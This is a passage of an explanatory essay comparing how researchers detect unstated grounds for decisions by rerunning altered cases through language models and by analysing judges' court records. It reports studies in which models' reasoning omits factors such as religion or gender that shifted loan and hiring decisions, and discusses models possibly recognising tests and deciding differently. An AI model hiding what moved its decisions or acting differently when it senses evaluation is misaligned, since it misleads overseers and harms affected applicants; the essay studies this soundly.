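# Measuring the unstated grounds of decisions: rerunning cases through language models and inferring influences from court records

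## Stated grounds, operative grounds and two ways of measuring the difference

Judges normally give reasons for their decisions. A language model, a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, can also write a decision and a justification when given a case file and asked to rule on it. The reasons that judges and models give may leave out a factor that affected the decision. Researchers look for these factors in two main ways. With models, they submit the same case twice with one detail changed and compare the answers. With judges, they mostly search court records (dockets, judgments and case files) for patterns that the law does not explain.

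### Legal realism and the comparison with models

The American legal realists of the early twentieth century already suspected that judicial opinions leave something out. They held that in most litigated cases, the legal materials could justify more than one outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, they thought non-legal reasons, such as a judgment of fairness, explained why the judge chose one outcome over another. Their opponents, the formalists, thought judges reach results by applying rules to facts.

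Hutcheson (1929), a sitting federal judge, described in *The Judgment Intuitive* how he decided hard cases. He went through all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He distinguished the judgment itself from what he called "the rationalization by the judge on that pronouncement". In one patent case, he recalled, he followed his hunch and found for the patent, then wrote an opinion so full of legal language that both sides accepted the result. Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, rejects as inaccurate the popular summary of realism, in which judges follow their own moral or political tastes and pick a rule afterwards. That summary does not fit Hutcheson well either, since his hunch came only after he had studied the case. A judge who writes the opinion after reaching a decision may still state in it the considerations that prompted the hunch.

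The comparison with language models now matters in practice. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60 percent of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. Legal scholars disagree about how much explanation to require of such tools. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses the "universal inscrutability argument", which holds that brains and language models are equally inaccessible, so a model's legal decision requires no more explanation than the law already demands for a judge's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites a contrary view, that AI systems are "relative white boxes" compared with human cognition. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects to legal interpretation by models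 because society accepts judicial opinions for working forward in a principled way from sources to a conclusion, and a persuasive text from a model does not prove that the model did this. Hutcheson's patent opinion does not fit that description of judges well, since he said he reached the conclusion first.

How far written reasons depart from what moved the decision is partly an empirical question, and answering it takes some definitions.

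### Three kinds of ground

Suppose a judge orders a defendant detained until trial. The written reasons cite flight risk because the defendant has missed two court dates and has no steady job. Suppose also that the same judge, with the same file, would have released him if he had come to court in a pressed suit instead of a stained tracksuit.

Flight risk is a *stated ground* here, a consideration given in the written reasons to support the decision. Dress is an *operative ground*, a factor that would have changed the decision, or its probability, if it alone had been different. Dress is also an *unstated ground*, because it is not given in the reasons as support for detention. It would still be unstated if the description of the hearing mentioned the tracksuit in passing.

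Flight risk may well have been operative too. If the defendant had never missed a court date, the judge might have released him even though he wore a tracksuit. Finding an unstated ground therefore does not make the stated one a pretence. Sometimes, though, a stated ground is not operative. The judge may list the lack of a steady job and yet would have detained the man even if he had one.

An *extra-legal factor* is one that the law does not allow to count towards the decision. Which factors are extra-legal depends on the place and the question. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes New York law as confining bail decisions to flight risk, while many judges there also weigh public safety and the seriousness of the charge. In most other states, judges must consider several factors. A judge may state an extra-legal factor openly, as when a New York judge cites public safety in a bail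 decision. An unstated ground can also be lawful, for example when a judge is swayed by a relevant earlier conviction but does not mention it.

The tracksuit example is invented, but real records show something similar. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, compared judges' pretrial decisions with defendants' mug shots. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters of defendants. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was smaller, at 4.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that grooming caused the 5.5-point difference.

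### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express the difficulty by writing Y(1) for the decision on a case when some factor is present and Y(0) for the decision on the same case when the factor is absent. Suppose the factor is shabby dress, with 1 standing for detention and 0 for release. In the invented case Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the effect of dress is Y(1) − Y(0) = 1. The effect is zero if the judge would detain the defendant in any clothes, since both values are then 1, or would release the defendant in any clothes, since both are then 0. Dress is an operative ground only where the two values differ.

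A court record shows only one of the two decisions. If the defendant wore a tracksuit, the record contains Y(1) but not Y(0), the decision the judge would have made if the same defendant had not worn one. A well-dressed defendant in another case does not supply the missing value, because the two cases differ in other ways. If people who dress well for court also tend to have jobs and fewer missed court dates, then a difference in detention rates mixes the effect of the clothes with the effects of those other differences.

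A researcher can partly solve this problem with an experiment that randomly assigns each judge one of two versions of a case. The two groups of judges should be alike on average, so the difference between their detention rates estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). The researcher still observes only one of the two values for each judge.

With a language model, a researcher can obtain both Y(1) and Y(0). A model is a fixed set of numbers, and Posner and Saran note that the programming interface through which they used OpenAI's GPT-4o kept no memory between submissions. A researcher can therefore submit the bail file with the tracksuit, note the answer, change the line about clothing and submit it again. A judge would remember the file and might well guess the purpose. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same file can produce different rulings. Y(1) and Y(0) then become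 probabilities, which the researcher estimates from repeated submissions. Posner and Saran ran each of their four versions of a case 25 times, with the same 25 random starting points for every version. Judges may be no steadier. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that even the same judge may decide two identical cases differently. There is no practical way to count how often that happens in ordinary court work.

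Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, saw this as a large advantage for discrimination law. People who have discriminated may lie about it or may not know they did it. An investigator with access to an algorithm can change one feature of any candidate, rerun the program and see how the decision changes, without having to understand the code. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, wants to make the technique a legal right called "counterfactual interrogation". An applicant rejected by a lender's system could submit altered versions of the application and use the results in an appeal, while the lender kept the system's internals private.

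### Influence and disclosure

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, reads like an account of how the model reached its decision, much as a judicial opinion reads like an account of how the judge reached a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) treat the chain of thought as another output to check, not as a record of the computation. Hutcheson's distinction between a judgment and its rationalization is a reason to treat opinions with the same caution.

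The distance between stated and actual grounds has two components. One is influence, or how often a factor moves the decision. The other is disclosure, or how often the reasons cite the factor in the cases where it did move the decision. The share of all cases that turned on an unstated ground is the product of the first number and the complement of the second:

share of cases with an unstated ground = share moved × (1 − disclosure rate)

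Two very different decision-makers can arrive at the same product. Suppose that each decides 1,000 cases.

| | Decision-maker A | Decision-maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the factor moved the decision | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Of these, cases in which the reasons cite the factor | 10 | 210 |
| Of these, cases in which they do not | 90 (90%) | 90 (30%) |
| Unstated ground, as a share of all cases | 9% | 9% |

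The factor influences B's decisions three times as often as A's, but B discloses it far more reliably. Someone who read only the reasons would find the factor 10 times in A's work and 210 times in B's, and would probably think B much worse. Yet an appeal court reading those reasons could identify seven in ten of B's affected decisions, while it would miss nine in ten of A's, which only a test that changes the factor would reveal. The 9 percent figure alone does not show which situation one is in, and neither does a study that measures influence or disclosure but not both.

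Arcuschin and colleagues include both components in their definition of an "unverbalized bias". A factor qualifies if it shifts a model's decisions by more than chance and the model's reasoning text cites it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs of cases where the decision changed. They exclude pairs where the decision stayed the same, because those give no evidence of an influence to disclose. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 ruled on 2,500 loan applications with and without added details about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair that differed by a single sentence, the model's stated reason for rejecting one version was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other version, which had the same ratio, on the ground that general creditworthiness outweighed it. Among the responses where the decision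 changed, 12.4 percent cited religion.

These two figures should not be put into the formula above, because the 3.7 points are a difference between two approval rates. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in that difference, so the share of changed decisions can be larger, and religion may have influenced the changes in both directions. Arcuschin and colleagues also count a factor as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Under the definitions used here, a judge who writes that the tracksuit carried no weight but was in fact swayed by it has left an operative ground unstated.

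### Experiments and records, judges and models

Researchers mostly test models and observe judges because it is convenient. Judges do occasionally take part in experiments, so Kleinberg and colleagues went too far when they called experimenting with a decision-maker's behaviour "impossible with humans". In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. They upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, but none of their written rationales mentioned sympathy. Posner and Saran later repeated this experiment on language models. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that a second experiment, by Klerman and Spamann, found no effect of sympathy on judges. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave six sets of short written cases to three language models, to laypeople and to legal professionals, including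 judges.

A researcher can also study an automated system through the decisions it has already made. Stewart cites the American case of *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, which settled in 2023 for $365,000. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, showed from the pattern of results across applicants that the company's hiring algorithm filtered out people over 55. Posner and Saran could find no comparable body of rulings by language models to analyse, since no court had used one as a judge. If a court did, researchers could analyse the model's logs in the same way as a docket.

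| | The researcher changes a factor | The researcher studies existing decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Spamann and Klöhn: one appeal, with a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant | Ludwig and Mullainathan: detention rates by how well-groomed defendants looked |
| Models and other algorithms | Arcuschin and colleagues: loan applications with and without details about religion | The case that Stewart cites: a hiring algorithm's results by applicants' age |

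The methods in the left-hand column supply the missing potential outcome, or at least its average, but usually for cases that a researcher wrote or adapted and in which nobody goes to jail. In the right-hand column the cases and consequences are real, but each case has only one outcome. Some researchers try to combine the two. Ludwig and Mullainathan followed their analysis of court data with a laboratory experiment. Participants saw criminal records next to mug shots that a computer had randomly altered to look better or worse groomed, and they were more willing to detain the people who looked worse groomed. The experiment made the variation in grooming random, but the participants were not judges.

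The most common comparison is between a rerun of a model and a study of court records, which are diagonally opposite in the table. Both the decision-maker and the method differ, so either could explain a difference between the two numbers.

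## Rerunning the same case through a language model with one thing changed

Rerunning a case gives both potential outcomes for the same file, but turning them into an estimate takes several steps. The researcher's choices in those steps can change the estimate a great deal.

### The procedure

1. Choose the factor and the two values to compare. In the bail example these might be a stained tracksuit and a pressed suit. The comparison matters, because a tracksuit may have one effect compared with a suit and another compared with a file that does not mention clothes.
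2. Write two versions of each case that differ only in that factor. An added sentence also makes the file longer, so a careful researcher prepares a further version with an irrelevant sentence in the same place.
3. Submit each version in a separate session, preferably several times. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model picks the likeliest word each time. At temperature 1 it draws words in proportion to the probabilities it has computed.
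4. Sort the pairs by whether the two decisions agree and, where they disagree, by direction.
5. Check whether the disagreements lean one way by more than chance. For yes-or-no decisions the usual tool is *McNemar's test*.
6. Resubmit some files unchanged, or with harmless rewording, and count how many decisions change anyway. That share is the *noise floor*.

Suppose a researcher does this with 1,000 bail files and submits each version once.

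| | Released in the tracksuit | Detained in the tracksuit |
|---|---|---|
| Released in the suit | 500 | 60 |
| Detained in the suit | 40 | 400 |

The model releases 560 of the 1,000 defendants when they wear suits and 540 when they wear tracksuits, so the *net effect* of the suit is 2 percentage points. The *flip rate* is 10 percent, because 100 of the decisions change in one direction or the other.

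McNemar's test ignores the 900 pairs that agree. If dress had no net effect, each of the other 100 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the researcher is asking how surprising it would be to get 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.057. The evidence that the suit helps is therefore borderline, even with 1,000 files.

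### What remains above the noise floor

Suppose that resubmitting the files unchanged flips 8 percent of decisions. About 80 of the 100 disagreements could then have happened without any change of clothes. Random flips should go about 40 each way, so they do not bias the net effect, and the estimate stays at 2 points. But the flip rate is only 2 points above the 8 percent floor, and this excess is uncertain, because the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the researcher measured the floor on a separate set of 1,000 files.

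It would also be wrong to conclude that dress decided 2 percent of the cases. Write p₁ for the probability that the model releases a given defendant in the suit and p₀ for the probability in the tracksuit. Two independent runs, one of each version, disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁). Two runs of the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) over the two versions. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

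excess flip rate = average of (p₁ − p₀)²

The suit could produce a net effect of 2 percentage points by moving 20 defendants in 1,000 from certain detention to certain release. It could also do so by raising the chance of release by 50 points for 60 defendants and lowering it by 50 points for 20 others. To tell these situations apart, the researcher has to submit each version of each file many times and estimate p₁ and p₀ for each case.

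Even with the temperature set to 0, a model's answers can vary between identical runs. *Silicon Formalism* cites an experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked several models which party should win a legal dispute. At that setting, some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the disputes. Rewording can add to this variation, since Choi found that models are highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt. Any edit to a case file also rewords it a little, so it is usually fairer to compare the edit's effect with the variation caused by rewording alone than with the variation between identical runs.

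A model's decisions can change often when a factor changes and still show no net effect. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, had 20 models play jurors in invented US criminal cases, with and without a courtroom statement by the defendant. Gemini 3 Flash gave a milder verdict after the statement in 15.0 percent of comparisons and a harsher one in 5.3 percent, while the figures for GPT-5.5 were 8.8 and 9.0 percent. The flip rates are similar, at 20.3 and 17.8 percent, but the net shift towards milder verdicts is 9.7 points for Gemini and practically zero for GPT-5.5. McNemar's test would find no significant effect for GPT-5.5. Perhaps the statements helped some defendants and hurt about as many others, or perhaps most of the changes were random. Only a noise floor could distinguish these explanations.

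### Loans, job applications and university admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues' definition of an unverbalized bias has two conditions. The first is that the factor shifts decisions beyond chance, which they check with McNemar's test. This test measures the net effect, so a factor that flips many decisions equally in both directions does not qualify. The second is a 30 percent limit on disclosure, for which they count a factor as cited if the model gives it as a reason in its response to either version of a pair.

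Most researchers decide in advance which factors to test, but Arcuschin and colleagues had a model, OpenAI's o3, read 30 applications from each dataset and propose attributes that might sway a decision. A second model wrote the paired versions. A third judged whether each edit had changed anything besides its target, and this check removed 42 percent of the proposed attributes. The datasets contained 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, but no legal cases. Seven models decided them at a temperature of 0.7, with one response per version.

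Testing many factors risks false alarms, since one test in twenty will pass a 5 percent threshold by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 factors per model and divided the threshold by that number. The 52 effects that passed this stricter threshold were small, between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. The two decisions differed in between 5 and 20 percent of pairs.

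The net effect and the flip rate can differ widely. In the loan example from the previous section, religion moved Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points. The published p-value, about one in a million, implies that the decision differed in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The flip rate was therefore about 14 percent, nearly four times the net effect. Because each version received only one response, the number of those flips that would have happened if the same prompt had been resubmitted unchanged cannot be determined.

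Pairing the cases makes the estimate much more precise. Arcuschin and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points for the religion effect, using a formula meant for two independent groups of applicants. An interval that accounts for the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. Their use of this formula probably also explains why a third of their intervals include zero even though every effect passed a strict significance test.

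To test whether the method detects known biases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans on a particular ground without mentioning it. The method detected 34 of these 40 planted biases. It also correctly set aside all 40 cases in which they told the model to state the ground. But they told the model to *always* approve or reject on that ground, so these results show little about how well the method detects biases of 3 points.

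In another, less reassuring check, they rewrote the edits for nine hiring factors three times and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. The four factors that had earlier counted as significant biases, which concerned race, gender and knowledge of Spanish, shifted acceptance by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The other five, which had not counted as significant biases, shifted it by 0.9 to 3.1 points. These included skill with Microsoft Office and willingness to relocate, which an employer might reasonably value. Still, when such ordinary additions move decisions as much as race does, a researcher needs to compare the edit of interest with other edits as well as with the original file.

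### Altered Chinese judgments

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied reruns to 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They varied 65 attributes, which they call labels. Some labels concern the crime or the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity and savings or the season of the offence. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's religion, the level of the court, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The 65 labels have 161 possible values in total, giving 177,100 versions of the case facts. Hu and colleagues did not vary a label for crimes where the law makes it relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in bribery cases.

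The prompt told each model to act as a judge and return only the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months, with no explanation. Because the models gave no reasons, the experiment measures what influenced their decisions but not whether they disclosed those influences.

*Inconsistency*, one of three measures that Hu and colleagues report, is the share of judgments in which the model's output changes when the value of a label changes. This is a strict flip rate, since even a sentence of 37 months instead of 36 counts as a change. At temperature 0, it ranged from 7.5 percent for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8 percent for LFM 40B, with a median of 17.3 percent across 15 models.

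*Bias* is a consistent shift in one direction. Hu and colleagues estimated it by regressing the logarithm of sentence length on the label, comparing each judgment only with altered versions of itself. They then counted the labels whose effect was significant at the 10 percent level. About one label in ten would pass this test by chance even if none had any effect. The count ranged from 12 labels for LFM 40B to 39 for Phi 4, and it exceeded what chance could explain in 14 of the 15 models. Many of the effects make no legal sense. For example, GLM 4 gave sentences about 7 percent longer when the presiding judge had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan.

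The direction of an effect often depends on the model. Hu and colleagues write that models generally treated women more leniently where sex mattered, but the coefficients they list are mixed. GLM 4 and Qwen2.5 72B gave women shorter sentences, while GLM 4 Flash, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini Flash 1.5 gave them longer ones (about 11 percent longer for Gemini).

*Imbalanced inaccuracy* compares the model's sentence with the one the court imposed. Suppose the court gave a man and a woman 150 months each. A model that gives the man 100 months and the woman 200 is biased, but it is equally inaccurate for both. A model that gives the man 150 and the woman 200 is biased and less accurate for the woman. Hu and colleagues found significant imbalances of this kind in 14 of the 15 models. Accuracy was poor overall, with an average error of 65 months.

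The study also shows, unintentionally, how much randomness alone can raise inconsistency. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, Nova Lite's inconsistency went from 18.6 to 83.7 percent. The cases and the edits were the same, so the increase must come from randomness. For Phi 4, inconsistency rose from 17.3 to 76.5 percent while the number of labels with a significant effect fell from 39 to 12. Phi 4 would therefore seem far more sensitive to irrelevant facts if judged by its flip rates, but much fairer if judged by the significance tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide remaining biases, which is plausible, because a shift of a given size is harder to detect when sentences vary more at random.

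| | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | QwQ-32B (March 2025); GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025); Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025); Grok 4.1 Fast (November 2025); Gemma 3 12B and 27B (2025) |
| Hu and colleagues | GLM 4 (January 2024); Gemini Flash 1.5 (May 2024); Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024); GLM 4 Flash (August 2024); Qwen2.5 72B and LFM 40B (September 2024); Gemini Flash 1.5 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (October 2024); Nova Lite, Nova Micro and DeepSeek V3 (December 2024); Phi 4, DeepSeek R1-32B, LFM 7B and Mistral Small 3 (January 2025) |

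All of these models are at least a year old. Hu and colleagues found no sign that the newer models in their group were fairer, but the group covers only about a year of releases, and most of the models in it are small.

### Background that the file does not mention

A rerun is supposed to change only one thing about a case. The researcher can guarantee this for the text of the case file, but not for what the model infers from it.

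Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised 2025) shows that changing one detail in a prompt can change what the model assumes about others. They had GPT-4o mini play a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products and varied the price from zero to twice the normal amount. When the price was higher, the model gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days before the product expired. In a real experiment, none of these would depend on a price the researcher had picked at random.

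Simulated demand also looked wrong because it first rose with the price and then fell. Among 991 Americans who answered a similar survey, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia think the prompt is ambiguous. It could mean either "what does the shopper do when someone *sets* the price to $6?" or "what does the shopper do when the price *happens to be* $6?" In causal notation, these are P(Y | do(D)) and P(Y | D), where D is the price and Y the purchase. In ordinary life, a high price is evidence about the kind of shop and the prices of other goods, and a model trained on ordinary text will use that evidence.

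Something similar may explain one of the results on Chinese judgments. The level of the court was among the labels with the most widespread effects, and GLM 4 gave sentences about 7 percent longer when a high court heard the case instead of a primary court. Hu and colleagues point out that higher courts typically handle more serious cases. A model might treat the high court as a sign that the crime was worse than it appears from the file.

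Gui and Toubia discuss two remedies. One is to state the missing background in the prompt, so that the model does not have to infer it. When they added the shopper's demographic details, the simulated purchases came closer to the human ones. But when they also stated the price of a rival drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, unlike real shoppers. In another test, they increased the number of characteristics describing each shopper from 14 to 30. The model's errors shrank at first and then grew, perhaps because it gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

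Their preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and what range it is drawn from. This reduced the error in every model they tried, by anywhere from 1 percent to more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between simulated and actual purchase rates fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large.

Neither remedy carries over easily to a search for unstated grounds. Gui and Toubia want the model to predict what people would do, and telling it about the experiment improves its predictions. A researcher studying the model's own decisions wants to know what it does when nobody explains the experiment, because a real case file would not say that the defendant's clothes had been picked at random.

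The inferred background is also less of a problem for that purpose. If the model detains the defendant in the tracksuit and releases him in the suit more often than the noise floor would allow, the description of his clothes made the difference. The effect may come from the tracksuit itself or from an inference that the man is unemployed. The researcher can test this by stating in both versions that he has a steady job. If the effect disappears, the inference about work is a likely explanation, although the added sentence may also have reduced the weight the model gave to his clothes. A judge could make the same inference, and it would be an unstated ground for the judge too.

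### Race and status as bundles

A deeper objection concerns factors such as race and social status, and it applies even when the file leaves nothing out. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls the usual counterfactual model of discrimination "wrong" and argues that researchers cannot detect discrimination by imagining the same person with a different race. In her view, a race is made up of social meanings and practices, so it is not a separate attribute that can be changed while everything else stays the same. To call an action discriminatory, one needs an account of those meanings and a moral theory of what fair treatment requires in light of them.

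Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reject the common reply that the decision-maker responds only to *perceived* race, which a researcher can change by changing a name on a file. They cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher then has to decide whether those beliefs are part of perceiving race. If they are, holding class and criminal record fixed removes part of the effect under study. If they are not, the researcher needs a reason to exclude them, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suspect is often an unstated view about which kinds of unequal treatment are unfair. They want researchers to state and defend these assumptions, but they do not think testing for discrimination is impossible.

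Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection in general form. A factor can be a cause in a causal model only if one can intervene on it separately from the other variables. Race fails this condition, because anyone who changes it also changes the things that make it up. Suppose a CV lists Howard University, a historically Black institution. If a researcher changes the applicant's race but not the university, the university no longer means the same thing. It seems to follow that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

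Mossé and colleagues answer that race and its components belong to different levels of description. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. The colour can't change from red to blue without the exact shade changing too, but red is still a cause of the pecking. In the same way, race causes an outcome if changing race, by changing some of the features that constitute it, changes the outcome. The researcher must say which features those are, and critics can then dispute the choice. Different choices can lead to different verdicts about whether discrimination occurred.

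This reply works well for reruns, because the edit is a written record of the choice. Arcuschin and colleagues changed gender in several ways, by swapping pronouns, changing a first name from Neil to Neila, and adding phrases such as "male Director". Not every edit produced a detectable, unverbalized effect in every model, but those that did all favoured women. This consistency gives some support to the claim that gender itself influenced the decisions, rather than a peculiarity of one name. If the effects had pointed in different directions, it would have been safer to claim only an effect of pronouns or of names.

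Kohler-Hausmann's moral point still applies, because a rerun can show that a name changed a decision, but showing that this was wrong takes a separate argument. Under the definitions used here, an operative ground need not be improper, so researchers can measure it before anyone settles that argument.

### Cases the model has seen before

A model's training text may include published judgments, so the model might reproduce a case's outcome instead of deciding the case afresh. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may also pick up statistical patterns from court documents in general.

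Recall would affect both versions of a pair, so it should not create a difference between them, but it could hide one. If the model has memorized the court's 36-month sentence, it may answer 36 months whatever savings the file lists for the defendant. The measured effect would then be smaller than the effect on a new case.

In the Chinese experiment, the model missed the real sentences by 65 months on average, so it probably wasn't recalling most of them, though it could have recalled some. Researchers can avoid this problem by using judgments issued after the model's training ended, or by inventing cases, as Wu did. But Wu deliberately chose controversial cases, and a small factor is more likely to change the outcome of a close case than a clear one, so the flip rate may be higher than in ordinary court work.

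### Models that recognise a test

A model might also detect that a file is part of an experiment and decide differently than it would in real use. Some edits make this easy. For example, a real judgment would be very unlikely to mention that the presiding judge is bisexual. When Hu and colleagues changed the place or time of a crime, they also added an instruction that the new detail should override any conflicting description later in the file.

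The results of Arcuschin and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. When they pooled the unverbalized biases of six models, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Experiments with human employers have often found the opposite. In a well-known study that Mossé and colleagues describe, CVs with typically white names received 50 percent more callbacks than CVs with typically Black names. Training against discrimination may have made the models overcorrect everywhere, or mainly when a file resembles a discrimination test. Researchers cannot tell which from the decisions alone.

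Grok 4.1 Fast explicitly discussed demographic details far more often than the other models. In one loan case it called these details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark could come from the model treating the case as a possible test, or just from a habit of going through everything in the file.

The design of the rerun partly guards against the model recognising a test, because the model receives each version separately and never has the contrast that would reveal the purpose. Researchers can strengthen this protection by choosing details that real files contain and placing them where a clerk would. They can also search the reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without writing so. If the model treats both versions as tests, the comparison still validly measures how it behaves in tests. Only records of its actual use could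 confirm whether it behaves the same way in court. Gui and Toubia prefer to announce the experiment to the model, which would make this problem worse.

### What repeated runs sample

Submitting the same file to a model 1,000 times is statistically closer to asking one judge the same question 1,000 times, with the judge's memory wiped after each answer, than to surveying 1,000 judges. More runs give a more exact estimate of how often this model, with this prompt and temperature, releases this defendant. They add no information about other defendants, other models or judges. *Silicon Formalism* reports that Choi sees this lack of genuine variability as a difficulty for experiments on language models in general.

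The difference affects the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher tests n cases and runs each pair m times. The effect of the factor varies between cases with variance V, and the random variation in a single pair of runs has variance W. The variance of the estimated average effect is then

V/n + W/(nm)

More runs per case reduce only the second term. If the effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that V = 0.04, and the model is undecided enough that W = 0.5, then the standard error is 2.3 points with 1,000 cases and one pair of runs each. With 20 cases and 50 pairs of runs each, it is 5.0 points for the same number of submissions. An analyst who treated the second set as 1,000 independent cases would greatly overstate its precision. Hu and colleagues avoided this mistake by grouping all versions of a judgment together when they calculated their standard errors.

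Testing more models helps only to a limited extent. The 16 models in their study are not a random sample. Several come from the same developer, and many were probably trained on much the same text, so they may share the same errors. Giving one model many characters to play does not help either. Wu's twelve jurors had different backgrounds and political views, but the same model played all twelve in each experiment, and the differences between them reflect what that model associates with a liberal law firm assistant or a conservative retiree.

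Running the same case through a language model many times measures how consistent that model is, but provides no information about other decision-makers. In an experiment with 61 judges, each judge decides only once, so the results can't show how consistent any one judge is. The spread of their decisions does, however, provide information about judges who did not take part.

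## What court records can show about why judges decided

Court records cover many more judges and cases than any experiment, but researchers using them must compare separate cases, which may differ in ways the data do not show.

### Facts the judge saw and the dataset lacks

Suppose a bail judge ignores what defendants wear. She detains 60 percent of defendants who have missed a court date and 20 percent of those who have not. Suppose also that half the defendants in tracksuits have missed a court date, but only a quarter of those in suits have.

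| | In tracksuits | In suits |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 300 of 500 detained | 150 of 250 detained |
| Never missed one | 100 of 500 detained | 150 of 750 detained |
| All | 400 of 1,000 detained (40%) | 300 of 1,000 detained (30%) |

The detention rates differ by 10 percentage points, but different clothes would not have changed any defendant's outcome. A researcher with data on missed court dates would discover this by comparing defendants within each row. *Regression* makes this kind of comparison for many recorded factors at once and estimates the separate contribution of each. If the dataset lacks missed court dates, the regression attributes all 10 points to the clothes, an error called *omitted-variable bias*.

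Studies of race and sentencing have struggled for decades with relevant facts missing from their data. *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) gives criminal history and the quality of the defence lawyer as examples of facts that may differ by race and that a dataset may lack. It describes two reviews of 40 studies each. In the 1981 review, half the studies found no evidence of discrimination. In the 2000 review, most studies found that race affected whether defendants went to prison, but fewer than a quarter found that it affected sentence length.

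Researchers often call the part of a gap that remains after adjustment "unexplained", but it can come from grounds the judge stated. The adjustment can only account for what somebody entered in the database, which may omit reasons the judge wrote down. In the invented example, the judge would probably cite the missed court dates in her written reasons. The 10 unexplained points would then come entirely from a stated ground.

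Adjustment can also hide an unstated ground. Suppose an asylum judge finds an applicant's story not credible because the judge dislikes the applicant's manner. A researcher who adjusts for credibility findings will see no remaining effect of manner, even though it decided the case.

### Cases that drop out

Many disputes end without a judgment, and published collections leave out many of the judgments that are made. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) examines what records of decisions by single judges can reveal about how far the law constrains those judges. Fischman notes one condition, which is that the rule for including a case in the data must not depend on which judge heard it.

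Asylum claims in New York violate this condition if a researcher counts only the claims that judges granted or denied, as many studies do. Applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when they were assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum. Suppose a strict judge would grant 20 claims in 100 and a generous one 50. If 40 of the strict judge's weaker applicants give up, and 5 of the generous judge's, the grant rates among the remaining claims are 33 and 53 percent. The difference between the judges shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 19.

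Publication can distort the picture in the other direction. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia studied how often US appeal panels reverse trial judges nominated by presidents of the other party. The partisan pattern was strongest in published cases, but it also appeared in unpublished ones once they modelled reversal and publication together. This selection is especially awkward for anyone looking for unstated grounds, because they need cases with written reasons.

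Settlement also affects which cases judges decide. In a standard model that Fischman describes, the parties settle the strongest and weakest claims, leaving judges with those that either side might win. As with Wu's deliberately controversial cases, a minor factor may therefore have much more influence in litigated cases than it would across all disputes.

### Cases that are not in random order

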